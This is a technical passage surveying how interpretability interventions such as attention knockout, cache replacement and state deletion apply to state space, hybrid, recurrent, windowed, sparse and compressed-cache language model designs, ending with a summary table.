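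Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, directly cut connections between positions in state space layers. Such a layer's output can be written as a weighted sum over earlier positions, which gives it an implicit attention matrix, and they set single entries of that matrix to zero. They did this in nine neighboring layers at a time, on 672 facts that all their models had answered correctly, such as the owner of Beats Music.

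Blocking the path from the subject to the last position in later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2. GPT-2 relied on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the state space models relied on them in later ones.

Much of the subject's information evidently takes the direct path, since cutting that path had a substantial effect. The cut may still be incomplete, so a knockout with no effect would be hard to interpret in these models. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last position's contribution to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They couldn't explain this, but the block must have done something besides remove information, so experimenters should be cautious when interpreting such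 knockouts.

Researchers can also remove parts of the state instead of positions. Endy and colleagues sorted each layer's channels by how fast they lose information. Blocking the slowest third had about the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) ranked channels by their estimated influence on recall and found that removing the top 5 to 10% hurt recall more than removing random ones. Such tests show which part of the state holds long-lived information, but not which word the information came from.

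Young intervened at the moment of writing, so there was no need to trace the write afterward. At 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young either deleted one head's write or replaced it with a learned pattern of the same shape. Replacement kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deletion did in 92.4% of cases. Inserting chosen patterns at three times the usual strength over three positions could also make the model produce words it had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. These words appeared in every continuation, up from a third before. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same replacement test did no better than chance, so the method isn't yet a tool for large hybrids. Deleting a write also hides it from all later positions, whereas attention knockout can hide information from selected positions only.

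A model can have a state without relying on it. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) examined ordinary transformers converted so that each layer combines linear attention with a short attention window. Almost all of their accuracy came from the window. With only the linear part switched on, they did about as badly as with no attention at all. Models trained as hybrids from the start may differ, but switching the state off is a sensible first test of whether a model relies on it.

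For a couplet in Qwen3.5, blocking attention to the line break would leave 45 layers that could still carry "rabbit" to the end of the line. Cache replacement would miss this route too. The experimenter could copy the whole state of those layers along with the line break's cache entries, but this also replaces whatever the state holds about the rest of the first line. That problem doesn't arise if the two runs share the same text and differ only through one edit at the line break, because the edit is then the only source of difference between the two states. Young notes that Qwen3.5's software overwrites the state in place, so the experimenter has to save a copy before that happens.

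### Feeding a vector back as the next input

A model that reasons in latent vectors skips sampling for some steps. It doesn't choose a token and look up the embedding, but uses the last layer's output as the next input:

$$x_{t+1}^{0} = x_t^{L} \quad \text{in place of} \quad x_{t+1}^{0} = \mathrm{Embed}(w_{t+1}).$$

In a model as wide as Qwen3.5-397B, this vector would have 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, while a token from its vocabulary carries about 18 bits. As with the cache, the vector's figure is a capacity, and the model may use fewer bits.

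Vectors in ordinary models already contain more than the token the model writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied single vectors from written arithmetic reasoning into another run and found that they often held information that helped the second run solve the problem. Some led to a correct solution with much less text.

Feedback also removes the depth limit at these steps, because the last layer's output is fed back into the first layer. In the four-layer model, a choice of "rabbit" made in layer 4 would no longer be lost.

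Each fed-back vector can pass content to the next without attention, so blocking attention doesn't close this route. The vectors can also differ when the visible text is the same, so holding the text fixed doesn't close it either. But the route is narrow and easy to find, so an experimenter can replace one fed-back vector with the vector from another run while blocking attention to the earlier latent positions.

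If the model reasons this way first and then writes the poem in ordinary words, the usual argument that attention carries the plan applies again from the first word on, and the latent steps are additional positions that attention can read from. In a design such as *T^2MLR*, which feeds a middle layer's output back at every token, the plan can also travel through that feedback while the model writes the poem.

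### The Recurrent Transformer

Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, keep attention as the only carrier but change what it reads. The keys and values in layer $\ell$ come from that layer's own output, not from the output of the layer below:

$$k_t^{\ell} = W_K x_t^{\ell}, \qquad v_t^{\ell} = W_V x_t^{\ell}.$$

This creates a circular dependency, because a position also attends to itself and would need its own key before computing its output. The model therefore computes a temporary key and value from the layer's input, uses them only at that position, and stores the final pair for later positions.

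Layer 4 at "starving" can now read what layer 4 added at the line break. Reading no longer moves content up a layer, so content can pass through any number of relay positions within one layer. For example, layer 4 at "hunger" can read the choice, and layer 4 at "was" can then read it from "hunger". Oncescu and colleagues expect long chains to have less effect than short ones, but each position can still read the source directly.

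Layer 2 still can't read what layer 3 computed at an earlier position, so the mistake about the river bank is still possible. The feedback model of Fan and colleagues removes this limit too, but it trains more slowly because no layer can start on the next position until every layer has finished the current one. In the Recurrent Transformer, each layer can compute all its queries in advance. An exact reordering of the work then reduces the memory traffic for $N$ tokens from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$.

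Oncescu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens of web text. Lower loss is better.

| Layers | Standard transformer | Recurrent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.917 | 2.86 |
| 12 | 2.896 | 2.867 |
| 24 | 2.892 | Not reported |

The 6-layer Recurrent Transformer beat even the 24-layer standard model with the same number of parameters. Its cache is about 30% smaller than that of a 12-layer model. A single recurrent layer also did much better than a single standard layer on most of the artificial tasks tested, including copying. The models are small, and most of their multiple-choice scores were close to chance, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in models large enough to be useful.

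Attention knockout and cache replacement work here as before. But an experimenter who tests one layer at a time can no longer assume that a lower layer produced the content found in layer 4's cache.

### Windows, selection and eviction

Other designs leave attention as the only carrier but limit which entries it can reach. In a sliding-window layer, each position can read only the last $w$ tokens, including itself. Relays can extend this. A position reads something $w-1$ tokens back, whose entry already contains something from $w-1$ tokens before that, and so on through the layers. With $L$ such layers, the reach is

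$$L\,(w-1) \approx L \times w.$$

The 18 windowed layers of gpt-oss-120b could together reach back about 2,300 tokens, and the 50 in Gemma 4 31B about 51,000. These are upper limits, because every relay has to pass the content on, and the models Cai and Cai tested often failed to do so. Both gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B also have layers that can read the whole text directly.

A couplet fits inside any of these windows. In a longer text, a window can serve as a built-in knockout, because a windowed layer can get information about a source outside its window only from nearer positions. An experimenter who moves cache entries has to check that the software has kept them. Li found that splicing failed in Gemma models because their software discards entries outside the window, and fixed this by keeping all the entries and using the mask to enforce the window.

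Sparse selection allows attention to any position, but only to a few at a time. Batista and colleagues added it to the full-attention layers of six already trained hybrid models. At each step, a layer attends to the latest tokens, the first 256, and the blocks of 32 tokens that best match the query, which are chosen again every 32 steps. In one setting, this totaled about 1,500 positions. Average accuracy on 21 sets of long-text tasks stayed within half a point of the original in all six models. However, they restricted attention only during decoding, so the prompt was still processed with full attention and its tokens could have stored what the answer needed. In four of the models, the state layers could also have helped.

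Block selection complicates a knockout because, if the experimenter masks a source before the layer selects its blocks, the layer selects another block instead and reads something it would otherwise have ignored. Keeping the original selection fixed avoids this.

Eviction permanently deletes cache entries, usually those that have received little attention so far. In Qwen3, the heads that fetch a stored rhyme attend to its entry mainly near the end of the second line, so a system that judged the entry by its earlier use might delete it just before the model uses it. Batista and colleagues point out more generally that such methods fail when the evicted information matters later.

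Compression can shrink cache entries or merge them. Multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K3 uses, stores one short vector per token and expands it when needed. Each token keeps its own entry, and Li could move these entries after adjusting only the small part that encodes position. DeepSeek-V4 merges neighboring tokens into shared entries. If "grab it" and the line break fell into the same entry, no mask could separate the sound of the first line from a choice made after it. Li analyzed this case but did not test it.

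### Memory outside the model

Many AI agents save notes to a file and load them later. The notes return as tokens, so they carry only what the model wrote down. A plan survives if the model writes "end the next line with rabbit", but if it saves only the first line, a later session has to work out the rhyme again, even if the earlier session's cache held a choice of rhyme.

A system can also store the cache entries of its notes and splice them into later conversations. Li computed these entries from the notes alone, so they contain nothing from the conversation in which the model wrote the notes. On 1,540 questions about long dialogues, three Qwen3 models answered about equally well with spliced entries and with newly computed ones.

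The splicing failed where one note depended on another. Li gave Llama-3.1-8B decisions in which one line named the setting that mattered and another gave its value. When both lines were in the same block of notes, the model made the same decision as with a fully computed cache 76% of the time. When Li computed the two lines' entries separately, the rate fell to 46%. For unrelated facts, the same split lowered the rate by only 4 points. The second line's entries could not hold a conclusion that depended on the first line, because they were computed without attention to it.

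### Which interventions fit which design

| Design | What carries state, besides the written tokens | Can one source position be isolated? | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One cache entry per token | Yes | Knockout, path patching, cache replacement |
| Recurrent Transformer | Cache entries made from each layer's own output | Yes | The same, allowing for relays within a layer |
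| Sliding window | Recent cache entries | Yes, inside the window | Knockout of the source and of nearer relays |
| Sparse selection | The full cache, read in part | Yes | Knockout with the selection held fixed |
| Eviction | The surviving entries | Only if its entry survives | Knockout, and a comparison with the full cache |
| Latent attention | One compressed entry per token | Yes | Knockout, or replacement with positions adjusted |
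| Merged cache entries | One entry for several tokens | No, only the group | Blocking or replacing whole groups |
| State space or linear attention | A fixed-size state per layer | Only approximately | Deleting a write, removing channels, replacing the whole state |
| Hybrid | Cache entries and states | Only in the attention layers | Intervening on both together |
| Fed-back vectors | Cache entries and the latest vector | Only for the attention route | Replacing the vector and blocking attention |
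| Outside memory | Nothing, unless the system saves cache entries | Yes, in the text | Editing or removing the notes |
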